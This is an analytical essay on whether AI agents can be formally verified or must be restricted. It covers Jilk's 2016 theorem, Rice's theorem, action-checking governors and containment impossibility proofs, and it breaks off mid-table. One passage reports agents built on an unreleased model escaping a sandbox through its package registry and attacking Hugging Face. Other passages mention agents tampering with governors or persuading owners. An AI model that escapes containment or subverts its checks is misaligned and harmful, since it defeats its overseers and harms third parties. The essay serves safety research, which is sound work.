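# Restricting an AI agent's capabilities versus formally verifying its behaviour

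## What it means to prove that an agent behaves well

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a precise description requires. Chip designers apply it to microprocessors, and software engineers have applied it to train scheduling and to a complete operating-system kernel. Some AI safety researchers want to apply it to AI systems that act on their own. The other common way to make such a system safe is to restrict it, for instance by removing some of its motors or shortening the list of commands it can send. The two methods are hard to separate in practice, because restricting a system usually makes it easier to verify.

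Suppose the owner of a household robot that cleans, cooks and carries things has told it never to injure anyone. What would have to be in a proof that it never will?

### Agents and specifications

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, a robot, for example, sends an output $y_k$, such as a set of motor commands, and then receives an input $x_k$, such as a camera image and some distance readings. The sequence so far, $y_1x_1y_2x_2\ldots$, is the agent's history. The agent's policy is the rule, here a program, that maps each history to the next action. A general agent is meant to work across open-ended tasks and environments, so a robot that only vacuums is an agent but not a general one.

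A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Jilk writes it as a set $G$ of good histories. The robot meets the specification if, starting from any good history, it always picks an action that keeps the history good, whatever the sensors report next. "Never injure anyone" has the form of a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Bring the tea eventually" does not, because no finite wait proves that the tea will never come.

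Turning the owner's sentence into a set of histories is harder than it looks. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insults, lies and trespass count as "harm", and how likely a harm must be before a rule forbids the action. Almost anything a robot does could hurt someone, so a rule with no threshold for likelihood would prevent it from doing even the simplest chore.

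Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification captures what people want. NASA's *IV&V Overview* puts them as two questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that meets its specification without doing what people want. It is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it keeps dumping and collecting the same dirt. A proof that this robot maximises the dirt it collects could be flawless, because the mistake is in the specification. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify a specification in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal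 definition to check it against.

### Intentions, signals, movements and consequences

Jilk distinguishes an agent's intentions from its actions and from the consequences of those actions. For a robot, it helps to divide the actions further into the signals that the program emits and the movements that follow. A theorem about any of these could be reported as proof that the robot is safe, but each successive row of the table requires additional premises.

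| Subject of the theorem | Example | Premise added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | The planner never chooses a plan that its own model labels "injures a person" | The planning program runs as written |
| Output signals | The program never sends a fast-arm command straight after a distance reading under 50 cm | The software around the planner turns readings into the right labels, and plans into the right commands |
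| Physical actions | The arm never moves fast within 50 cm of a person | The sensors detect every person, nobody comes closer between readings, and the motors obey |
| Consequences | Nobody is injured | Slow contact does no harm, and no other chain of events hurts anyone, such as a fall over a bucket left on the stairs |

Most of these premises concern grounding, the link between symbols in a logical description and what sensors detect and actuators change. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions mundane sensor failures such as lens flare in video images and false radar reflections from manhole covers.

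The logic of the extra premises is older than the debate about AI. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote it as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $R$ is the requirement, a condition on the world; $S$ is the specification, a condition on signals at the machine's edge; $E$ is a description of the environment; and the symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ can be derived from what stands to its left. His example is a lift. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program cuts the motor as soon as the sensor switches on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. Let the brakes wear until the car coasts 12 inches, and the program still satisfies $S$ while the passengers trip over the step. For the household robot, $E$ has to include a world model, a mathematical description of how actions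 change the environment, and that environment contains children and hot soup.

Some requirements are impossible for any program to meet in a given environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts cannot distinguish between passengers, so no software can do this. Similarly, if a robot's sensors cannot detect a hand under a blanket, the robot is certain to avoid rolling over one only if it stays off blankets or does not move.

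Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a real case of a missing premise. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith argues that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, and that no comparable theory relates the model to the world. One can prove that a program will raise the voltage on a wire by three volts, but proving that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real also depends on whether the model matches the world.

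Smith's conclusion that "verification" was the wrong name for the technique seems too strong. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Lawrence Paulson (2025) answers a related objection from the philosopher James Fetzer, who held in 1988 that proofs about programs could guarantee nothing about physical computers. Paulson replies that theorems in physics are also about models, and they were good enough to land people on the moon. The objection works only against the view that a proof makes testing unnecessary.

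### Proof, testing and statistics

A proof can cover infinitely many histories without checking each one. Usually it does this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a robot driving down a hallway, the condition might be that its stopping distance is shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle. This holds at the start, when the robot is standing still. In each cycle, the program speeds up the robot only if the condition will still hold at the next reading, and otherwise it brakes. By induction, the condition always holds, provided that the brakes are at least as strong as the proof assumes and no obstacle approaches faster than the proof allows.

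Russell and colleagues give the general form of a theorem that an agent behaves well: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A verified agent can still do damage if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement.

The best-known large example of a verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices). The seL4 project has proved that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind this result, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct and that the hardware works to specification, has not been tampered with, and is running within its operating conditions. According to Paulson, the developers still test the unverified parts and the kernel's timing, and they validate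 the programming interface by checking that it is the one they intended. He adds that, on the evidence so far, people do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

Testing needs fewer assumptions about how the program works inside, but it covers only the cases someone tries. A driver can judge fairly well from a trip round the block how a car will climb a hill, but software tests don't support that kind of inference. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

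A statistical guarantee lies between the two. It states that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the chance of failure on a new case is at most $\varepsilon$. If the robot hands over a cup $n$ times without injuring anyone, and the trials are independent, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. To claim with 95% confidence that it injures someone in fewer than one handover per million, its makers would need about three million trials without an injury, all drawn from the same mix of homes and people that the robot will meet later. Russell and colleagues complain that such bounds for learning systems mostly depend on unrealistic conditions of this kind and still need prohibitively large samples. Proofs also have a probability of being right, in a sense, since a premise may be wrong. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) builds on the idea of estimating the probability that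 software is perfect, which lets an assessor combine a proof with statistical evidence about the whole system.

### What no program can decide

A universal verifier would be a program that takes the text of any robot program and determines whether it meets the specification. Such a verifier is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A question is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer for every input, so a sound and complete verifier that always finishes would show that this question is decidable.

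The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, D stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

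No verifier can determine, for every possible robot program, whether it obeys the rule "never send the command to strike". For any program T and input I, one can write a robot program that keeps the motors still while it runs T on I in memory, and sends the strike command if T finishes. This robot breaks the rule exactly if T halts on I, so a universal verifier could determine whether T halts by checking the robot's program, without running it. No program can do that for every T and I. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this construction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), with a routine that harms people in place of the strike command. The proof still works if the robot must respond promptly, because it can run one step of T in each cycle and stand still until T finishes.

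The same argument applies to behaviour other than striking. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that every non-trivial property of program behaviour is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof compares a program that runs forever and outputs nothing with a program B, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. A third program runs program T on input I, then behaves like B. It behaves like B if T halts and like the silent program if T does not, so a method for deciding whether it has the property would also decide whether T halts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that exchange signals with an environment, by treating the whole exchange as one computation that produces a history.

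Rice's theorem covers only properties determined by a program's inputs and outputs. Fox points out that two programs with identical outputs can differ in running time or in what they write to memory along the way. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that the robot must never hold the family's bank password in readable memory, even for a moment. Whether a program obeys that rule may still be undecidable, but showing this requires a separate proof. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that this helps little, since checking every input of $L$ bits takes $2^L$ runs. For one black-and-white camera image of a million pixels, at one byte each, $L$ is eight million.

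None of this means that a particular robot is beyond proof. Here is a complete robot program:

```
repeat forever:
    read the sensors, then send "stay still" to every motor
```

Reading a two-line program can be enough to prove that it never sends a strike command. By Rice's theorem, no single method can settle such questions for every program, but Melo and colleagues stress that this limit concerns arbitrary programs: "The keyword here is arbitrary." People who build robots need to verify only their own program, and they can write it with the proof in mind, as the seL4 developers did.

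Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For example, a robot could search through all proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic and strike if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the robot will never strike, but those axioms cannot prove this because they cannot prove their own consistency. Stronger axioms can prove it, so the difficulty, though real, depends on both the program and the axioms, and nobody needs to build a robot like that.

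The motionless robot is useless, and it would break the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Any verifier that always answers and never approves a dangerous program must reject some harmless ones, and the easiest programs to approve tend to be those that do little. The capability loss from a safety measure is the useful, acceptable behaviour that an agent loses because of it. This loss may be zero if some approved program does the same job as the rejected one. Jilk concluded that most proposed solutions strongly limit the agent, gloss over the uncertain connection between its reasoning and the physical world, or both. Any design that comes with a proof therefore raises the questions of what capability the agent gives up and what remains unproved about that connection.

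## Jilk's 2016 argument against certainty about general agents

Jilk wrote his paper to object to the "language of certainty" in the literature on safe AI, which at the time often used the words "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove". One of his targets was an article in which Russell and colleagues called for AI that is "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". The article formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It claims less certainty than the quoted phrase suggests, since it defines verification as methods that yield "high confidence".

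Jilk argues first that no general procedure can verify whether an agent obeys a rule about actions, and then that no such rule can guarantee good outcomes. He assumes that people agree on which outcomes are good, although he calls reaching that agreement an extremely difficult problem in its own right.

### The theorem

Let $X$ be the set of possible observations, $Y$ the set of possible actions, $H$ the set of all histories and, as before, $G$ the set of good ones. Jilk calls $G$ trivial if it contains no history or every history. Write $hyx$ for the history $h$ followed by the action $y$ and then the observation $x$. A specification is viable, in Jilk's sense, if the empty history is good and

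$$\forall h \in G\;\; \forall x \in X\;\; \exists y \in Y:\; hyx \in G$$

This condition is meant to ensure that a well-behaved agent never runs out of good actions.

Jilk also defines consequence-independence, which means that the last observation never affects whether a history is good. Formally, $hyx_a$ is good exactly if $hyx_b$ is, for any two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$. The requirement "never send the strike command" is consequence-independent, but "no cup ever breaks" is not, because the next camera image can show that a cup has broken.

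The property to verify is membership in $V$, the set of policies $P$ that keep every good history good:

$$\forall h \in G\;\; \forall x \in X:\; h\,P(h)\,x \in G$$

The condition covers all good histories, including those the agent would never produce by itself. Suppose a robot never picks up a knife, but would juggle one if it found it in its hand. If picking up a knife is allowed and juggling it is not, this robot lies outside $V$, even though it would never misbehave when started from scratch.

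For any non-trivial and viable $G$, no program can take an arbitrary policy and determine whether it belongs to $V$. Jilk proves this by describing one policy inside $V$ and one outside, and then applying Rice's theorem.

The bad policy is easy to find. Removing cycles one at a time from the end of any history outside $G$ eventually leaves a good history, because the empty history is good. The policy $P_B$ repeats the fatal action that followed this good history and takes one fixed action after every other history. It is computable because it is constant with one exception. For the good policy, $P_G$, Jilk picks an action after each good history that keeps the history good whatever observation follows. The proof's error is his claim that viability guarantees such an action.

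### Two gaps and a repair

Viability promises a suitable action for each observation, and the action may differ from one observation to the next. But the agent has to act before it observes. $P_G$ therefore needs a stronger condition, with the last two quantifiers in the opposite order:

$$\forall h \in G\;\; \exists y \in Y\;\; \forall x \in X:\; hyx \in G$$

Suppose a child plays with cups on a high shelf. In each cycle, a household robot holds a tray under the left or right end, and then its camera shows which end a cup fell from. A history is good only if the tray was under that end every time. This specification is non-trivial, and it is viable as Jilk defines it because each end has a matching tray position. But wherever the robot holds the tray, the cup may fall from the other end, so no policy belongs to $V$. A program that answers "no" to every policy is therefore always right, and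 the theorem as stated is false for this specification.

People who generate controllers automatically from specifications have long made this distinction. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) call a specification realizable if some system satisfies it without constraining the inputs. They also distinguish Mealy machines, which read the current input before choosing an output, from Moore machines, which choose an output before reading the current input. Jilk models his agents as Moore machines but gives them a viability condition suited to Mealy machines.

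The other gap is that $P_G$ has to be a program, because Rice's theorem is about programs, but a good action can exist at every turn even when no program can always find one. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a game of this kind, which Rabin published in 1957. Player A names a number $x_1$, player B answers with $x_2$, and A names $x_3$. A wins if $x_1 + x_2 = g(x_3)$, where $g$ is a fixed computable function, so anyone can check who has won. Infinitely many numbers never occur as values of $g$, but no program can list infinitely many of them. B can always win by choosing $x_2$ so that the sum is one of these missing numbers. A program that did this for every $x_1$ would produce an infinite list of missing numbers, so no such program exists. If an agent plays as B and its specification is "do not lose", a good policy exists, but no computer can carry it out.

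Both gaps close if $G$ is decidable and consequence-independent and the agent has finitely many actions. Consequence-independence makes the order of the quantifiers irrelevant, since an action that keeps the history good for one observation does so for all of them. $P_G$ can then try each action in turn, adding it and an arbitrary observation to the history, until a check shows that the result is in $G$. This takes at most one check per action. $P_G$ and $P_B$ are now both programs, one inside $V$ and one outside, so Rice's theorem applies.

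Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that hang and never return an action. If a verifier has to deal only with agents that always answer, some specifications become easy to check. For example, if a rule constrains only the first action, the verifier can run the agent for one cycle and check that action. The result still holds for any rule that an agent can break after arbitrarily long good histories. The argument uses the familiar robot that runs another program T in memory, one step per cycle. The robot follows $P_G$ until T halts and then breaks the rule if it can. This agent always answers, and it belongs to $V$ exactly if T never halts.

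So Jilk's result still holds for most rules people would write into a machine, and it is about as worrying as the corresponding result for arithmetic. *Design, Implement and Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument from Rice's theorem "proves too much", because it applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers". Jilk wouldn't disagree, since he calls his theorem unsurprising and says it does not rule out a manual proof about a particular agent.

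Under this repair, a rule about outcomes, such as "No cup ever breaks", must first become a rule about actions. One way is to permit an action only if no possible observation after it shows a broken cup. With a child on the shelf, that may leave the robot with no permitted action. The other way is to assume something about the environment, for instance that the child does not throw cups.

Chatterjee and colleagues study how to choose such assumptions. In their example, a circuit must eventually grant every request, but must not issue a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. No circuit can do this if the environment sends "cancel" forever. Assuming that "cancel" never arrives would fix this, but a circuit built on that assumption could ignore the signal. It is enough to assume that, after each request, "cancel" is absent in some later step. They show that there is sometimes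 no unique weakest assumption, so someone has to decide how much to assume.

### A proof for every revision, or a governor

Jilk would like a verifier to check each new version of an agent before it runs, just as software companies usually run automated tests on every change to a program before releasing it. He thinks this matters most as agents approach human ability, so that any runaway self-improvement starts from a good agent. Since no verifier can do this for all agents, the developers would have to construct a proof themselves and redo it after each change to the code. If the agent learns, the proof must also cover whatever it might learn from every possible history of observations.

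Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, had pointed to microprocessors as evidence that formal proofs about an AI agent's behaviour are feasible. Jilk replied that a chip's functional specification stays fairly stable once logic design begins, because engineers have built chips before. Nobody had built a general intelligence, so he expected its design to keep changing. He allowed one exception, "some breakthrough innovation in the methods of software theorem proving".

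Jilk's objection that a proof must be redone for each revision is much weaker than it was in 2016 if machines can now write proofs in large numbers. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a catalogue of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced from roughly 4,000 problems. Many of them come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Jilk's point about learning is less affected. If the agent might learn to do something bad, the statement to be proved is false, however easy proofs are to write.

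Jilk's own proposal avoids most of this work. He would place a "deontological governor" between the agent and its motors, a component that knows the history so far and inspects each proposed action. He compares it to a superego, and to the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed for military robots. In outline:

```
given a good history h and a proposed action y:
    for each possible action a, starting with y:
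        if h followed by a is good:
            send a to the motors and stop
```

If the household robot proposes a fast arm movement right after a distance reading of 40 cm, the governor might send "stay still" instead. The developers prove the governor correct once and confirm they have installed it properly. After that, they can rewrite the agent or let it learn without a new proof, because the same governor still checks every action it proposes.

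The governor is in effect $P_G$ with the agent's own suggestion tried first, so it too needs a decidable $G$ and must give its verdict before the next observation arrives. It could not enforce the rule about the tray and the cups. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues proved a precise version of this limit for monitors that can only stop a system. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is decidable in the relevant sense and every violation comes from an action the monitor can block, rather than an event it can only observe. For example, it can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows every request within three time units, because it cannot stop time from passing. Jilk's governor can also substitute actions, which helps here only if it has a delivery to send.

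Jilk himself notes some drawbacks. The governor $G$ depends on what the symbols mean, so a new camera or a stronger arm requires a new $G$. The specification must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. For example, a robot that can use a screwdriver could open its own casing, so the specification must describe all such attempts in terms of motor commands. Jilk suspects that this may create further computability problems.

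### Agents that build agents

The clearest case of an undecidable specification involves successors. Suppose one of the robot's possible actions is "install program T on a new robot and start it". If T misbehaves, the first robot has caused the harm indirectly, so $G$ should permit the action only if T always behaves well. But the theorem shows that whether T always behaves well is undecidable. A program that could decide $G$ could also decide this for every T, so no program can decide $G$. This is true even if the successors never build anything themselves.

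Jilk words this step slightly differently, but the conclusion is the same. He says that nobody can decide whether T "decides" the language of good histories, although what matters is whether T's own behaviour stays within that language.

As a partial remedy, Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor. Nobody then has to analyse T, because the governor checks whatever T proposes. But the successor must then have the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings. The household robot could give its successor a better planner, but not a second arm. Jilk also doubts whether one can always decide if a series of physical actions installs the governor correctly. He adds that other researchers' proposals for safe successors "invariably limit the functional capabilities" of the agent or its successors.

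### From good actions to good outcomes

Even if the governor works perfectly, someone still has to write $G$ so that good histories lead to good outcomes, using only the numbers that come from sensors and go to motors. Jilk argues informally that working backward from an outcome to the permitted actions requires a world model. Physics is incomplete, and chaotic effects limit prediction even where the laws are known. A robot that deals with people also needs models from psychology and sociology, which are far less successful. He again gives the example of microprocessors, where validating a chip does not ensure that its buyers will use it only to develop good AI.

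The rule "never kill a human" is hard to specify, even for a robot that recognises humans without error. If the rule refers to a list of methods, such as weapons and poisons, the list will be incomplete, and an agent that gains reward from a death will find a method that is not on it. If the rule is "do not be the cause of a human's death", the difficulty is defining "cause". Jilk makes a related complaint about layered robots, whose designers verify the high-level decisions but leave perception and movement out of the proof.

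Jilk concludes that validation would require "a complete and analytic physical model of the world". His argument doesn't support a claim that strong. A proof needs true bounds, though they can be crude. For example, proving that a robot will stop in time in a hallway requires only a lower limit on its braking force. If the engineers are unsure of the figure, they can use a lower one, and the robot will drive more slowly than it needs to. In such cases, ignorance about the world reduces capability without making the proof impossible. But somebody must be able to state a bound and have good reason to believe it. That is feasible for the force of a moving arm. There is no comparable bound for the effect of a year of daily conversation on a lonely owner, so Jilk's objection fully applies in that case.

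*Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives a more optimistic forecast for the models. It predicts, without demonstrating, that people will eventually be able to build mathematical models that humans can audit and that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. Jilk shows that such models did not exist in 2016 and that chaos limits what they could predict, but he does not show that models good enough for useful bounds are out of reach.

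Jilk argues that limiting what an agent can do, as an alternative to formally verifying its behaviour, "probably begs the question", for two reasons. An agent with an impoverished intelligence is less likely to be a *general* intelligence. And since nobody can fully know the consequences of actions, there is no clear line between limits that guarantee good outcomes and limits that still allow bad ones.

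Jilk's first reason conflates limits on intelligence with limits on power. A robot bolted to a table may reason as well as one that walks. Whether it still counts as general depends on the definition, and Jilk's is very demanding. He writes that general AI "by definition needs to be able to operate in any environment". By that standard, any restriction disqualifies an agent, and it is unclear whether a human would qualify. His second reason is better, because the bolted robot can still talk and might persuade its owner to do something dangerous. Someone also has to validate the restriction, as with any other rule.

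### The possibility that Jilk leaves open

Jilk's two criticisms of most proposed solutions also apply to his own governor, which restricts successors and depends on a $G$ that nobody has validated. But his claim about "most proposed solutions" is a judgement about a small number of papers, nearly all from the decade before he wrote, and not a theorem about every possible design.

Jilk writes that there is "apparently no way out of this tower of difficulties", but then says it might be possible to "thread the needle" by finding a computable specification that does not reduce the agent's capabilities below those of general intelligence. A governor could then enforce that specification.

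Nothing in the repaired theorem prevents this. The successor argument shows that no program can decide exactly which actions are good, but a governor does not need the exact boundary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes this point about gatekeepers that inspect programs. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Carried over to Jilk's setting, the requirement is a decidable set $G'$ with

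$$M \subseteq G' \subseteq G$$

where $M$ contains the histories that the agent must be free to produce if it is to count as general. $G'$ must also leave the agent a way forward, with at least one permitted action after every permitted history. If it allows the robot to lift a pan of boiling soup, it must also allow some safe way of putting the pan down.

Some loss is unavoidable when the exact boundary is undecidable. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of $n$ bits leaves out a compliant program of about $n$ bits. The omitted program in the proof obtains the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so few owners would miss it. Whether a decidable specification excludes anything that matters depends on what is in $M$. If generality required the freedom to build every well-behaved successor, no decidable $G'$ would fit, but one might if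 it is enough to build successors of a kind that the governor can check. Jilk does not settle which of these general intelligence requires, and he warns that even success would achieve only verification and leave validation still to be done.

### Whether anyone needed certainty

Jilk ends by recommending that people stop talking about proof of good outcomes "as though that is a possibility". He thinks comparison with perfect safety draws effort away from risks that people can reduce. He accepts that some methods he criticises may give some confidence that one approach is safer than another.

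A natural reply to Jilk is that safety engineers never asked for certainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made much the same point in its 2013 article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky, one of the people Jilk quoted for language of certainty, worked at MIRI. The article lists ways a "provably secure" system can fail. The specification may omit something an attacker can do, such as measuring the computer's power consumption. The proof may also be wrong. In 2009, researchers broke a digital signature scheme whose four-page security proof, published in 2007, contained an error nobody had noticed. MIRI concluded, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely wouldn't.

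The same article quotes Yudkowsky's 2005 explanation of why he wanted proofs. He wrote that a long proof is as reliable as a short one if the axioms are consistent, though proofs do not provide certainty because the axioms might be inconsistent. By contrast, if a system has 10,000 parts that each work with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, the probability that all of them work is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%. This is a good reason to want proofs, and Jilk's argument does not undermine it.

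The reply therefore removes much of the practical force of his conclusion, but his warning is still relevant because the language he complained about remained in use after his paper appeared. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool" in its case for building safe general AI. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that advocates of such approaches mostly expect proofs that effectively guarantee failure rates of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world.

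The comparison to ordinary engineering also has a problem. Past failure rates are a reasonable guide to whether a bridge will fail, because wind doesn't seek out the bridge's weak points. An agent may search for gaps in its restrictions if it gains something by getting through them. Kang and Kim report that in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, which had some connection to the internet. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that it had tested and validated the environment, but the agents had chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities. Passing those tests was poor evidence of what would happen once hundreds of capable agents were looking for a way out. A proof would have covered attacks that no tester had thought of, provided that its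 premises were true. But Kang and Kim think that even a proof that no exploit exists moves the remaining risk elsewhere rather than removing it.

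## Later impossibility proofs and what they leave possible

Jilk left open whether a specification that a program can check might still permit everything general intelligence requires. Several researchers have since argued that no such specification exists, or that only systems too limited to count as general can be formally verified. Most start from the halting problem or Gödel's theorem. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but the step from the theorem to the conclusion about AI is usually the weakest.

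### Regress and containment

The broadest claim is that nobody can verify anything with certainty. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, points out that whoever checks a proof can make a mistake, so someone should check the checker, and so on. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. More checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is "unverifiable". He also proposes that capability and control are a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so an agent can have more of one only by having less of the other.

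The regress is real, but it applies as much to the two-line robot that never moves as to a superintelligence. Four years later, in *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepted that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program that does not learn, and called such a program "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". If the regress doesn't prevent verification there, it can't be what makes a more capable program unverifiable. The conjugate pair could explain the difference, but it is only an analogy. Yampolskiy offers no inequality for capability and control like the one physicists derived for position and momentum.

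He also quotes the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, who said that nobody can verify the safety of a system with "truly unexpected behaviour", because nobody knows what it will do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But a proof doesn't have to predict behaviour in detail. A programmer may not know which move a chess program will make next, but can still prove that the move will be legal.

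Alfonseca and colleagues published their argument in a journal in 2021, five years after the first version. They imagine a function that determines whether a program $R$, given the state of the world $D$, will harm humans. Containing a machine then means blocking $R$ exactly when the function's value is "true". Their proof is the familiar one in which a program runs T and does harm if T halts. Here T arrives as part of $D$, so $R$ itself never changes, yet no algorithm can determine which inputs make it harmful. It therefore isn't always enough to reply that people need to verify only their own program. (The verdict on $R$ as a whole is easy, though. It is dangerous, because some inputs lead to harm.)

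To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. However, a machine can simulate any program without letting that program control its motors. Suppose a household robot runs whatever code its owner types in, but a fixed routine limits every motor command to a low speed. Nobody can predict in general what the code will compute, but a proof about the short routine shows that the robot never sends a fast command.

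Their definition of containment is also demanding. The control strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise, so a strategy that prevents all harm but also blocks some harmless actions doesn't count. They dismiss verification of restricted classes of programs because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since seL4 was verified even though it is written in C, which is Turing-complete for practical purposes. The second is better, and amounts to Jilk's point about validation. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not preclude practical work on the foundations of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves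 allow for approximate methods with a small but positive error rate.

### A verifier that has to abstain

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that either solve an instance of a task or abstain. A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three for tasks including planning and determining whether a program always stops.

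"Safe" in this sense has little to do with harm. A robot that makes only true statements could still strike someone, and one that is wrong about chess could be harmless. In a later version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan use the more fitting terms "accuracy" and "human-level reasoning". The result matters for an agent's behaviour mainly when the agent, or a gate that inspects its actions, has to judge programs.

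In the simplest case, a deterministic system $A$ always finishes, and outputs "well-behaved" only for programs that stop on every input. Consider this program, which can obtain its own text by a standard trick:

```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If $A$ outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever and $A$ is wrong. A safe $A$ therefore never outputs this, so the program takes the second branch and returns 0. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can therefore give a short proof that the program stops, but $A$ has to abstain.

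$A$ cannot use the same proof, because the proof assumes that $A$ is safe. If $A$ made that assumption and output the conclusion, the program would loop and the assumption would be false. People have the same difficulty with questions about themselves. If someone asks the robot's owner, "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, but a friend who sees her stay silent can correctly say "no" without being any cleverer than she is. Likewise, a second machine that assumes $A$ is safe can certify Gödel_program as easily as a human can, although it will have a Gödel_program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

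The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Gödel_program now takes two inputs, a program $P$ and a step-by-step record $r$ of $A$ examining $P$. If $r$ is a valid record that ends in "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs $P$ on the pair $(P, r)$ and returns "Not" followed by the result. Otherwise it returns 0. When $A$ is safe, Gödel_program always halts. But suppose some valid record ends with $A$ judging Gödel_program itself well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, Gödel_program has to return "Not" followed by its own output. The paper treats this as a contradiction because a program cannot have two outputs. In fact, the program would call itself forever and output nothing, so $A$'s verdict would be false. The lemma therefore needs the assumption that $A$ is safe, which the main theorem includes.

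The problem also arises on finite computers. For any time limit $N$, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within $N$ steps. The program runs $A$ on the question of whether the program itself will still be running after $N$ steps, and stops if $A$ outputs "yes". An early "yes" would be false, so $A$ has to abstain unless it runs for nearly $N$ steps.

### The calibrated version

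Never being wrong is a strict standard, so Panigrahy and Sharan also try a different one. Suppose $A$ uses randomness and outputs "halts" for some program with probability $p > 0$. They call $A$ calibration-safe only if the program halts with probability between $p - 0.25$ and $p + 0.25$, and they require the same for "does not halt". The new Gödel program runs $A$ on its own code many times, until a statistical test with a 1% error rate shows whether $A$ outputs "halts" more or less than half the time. The program then loops forever if the result is "more" and halts if it is "less".

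| How often $A$ outputs "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
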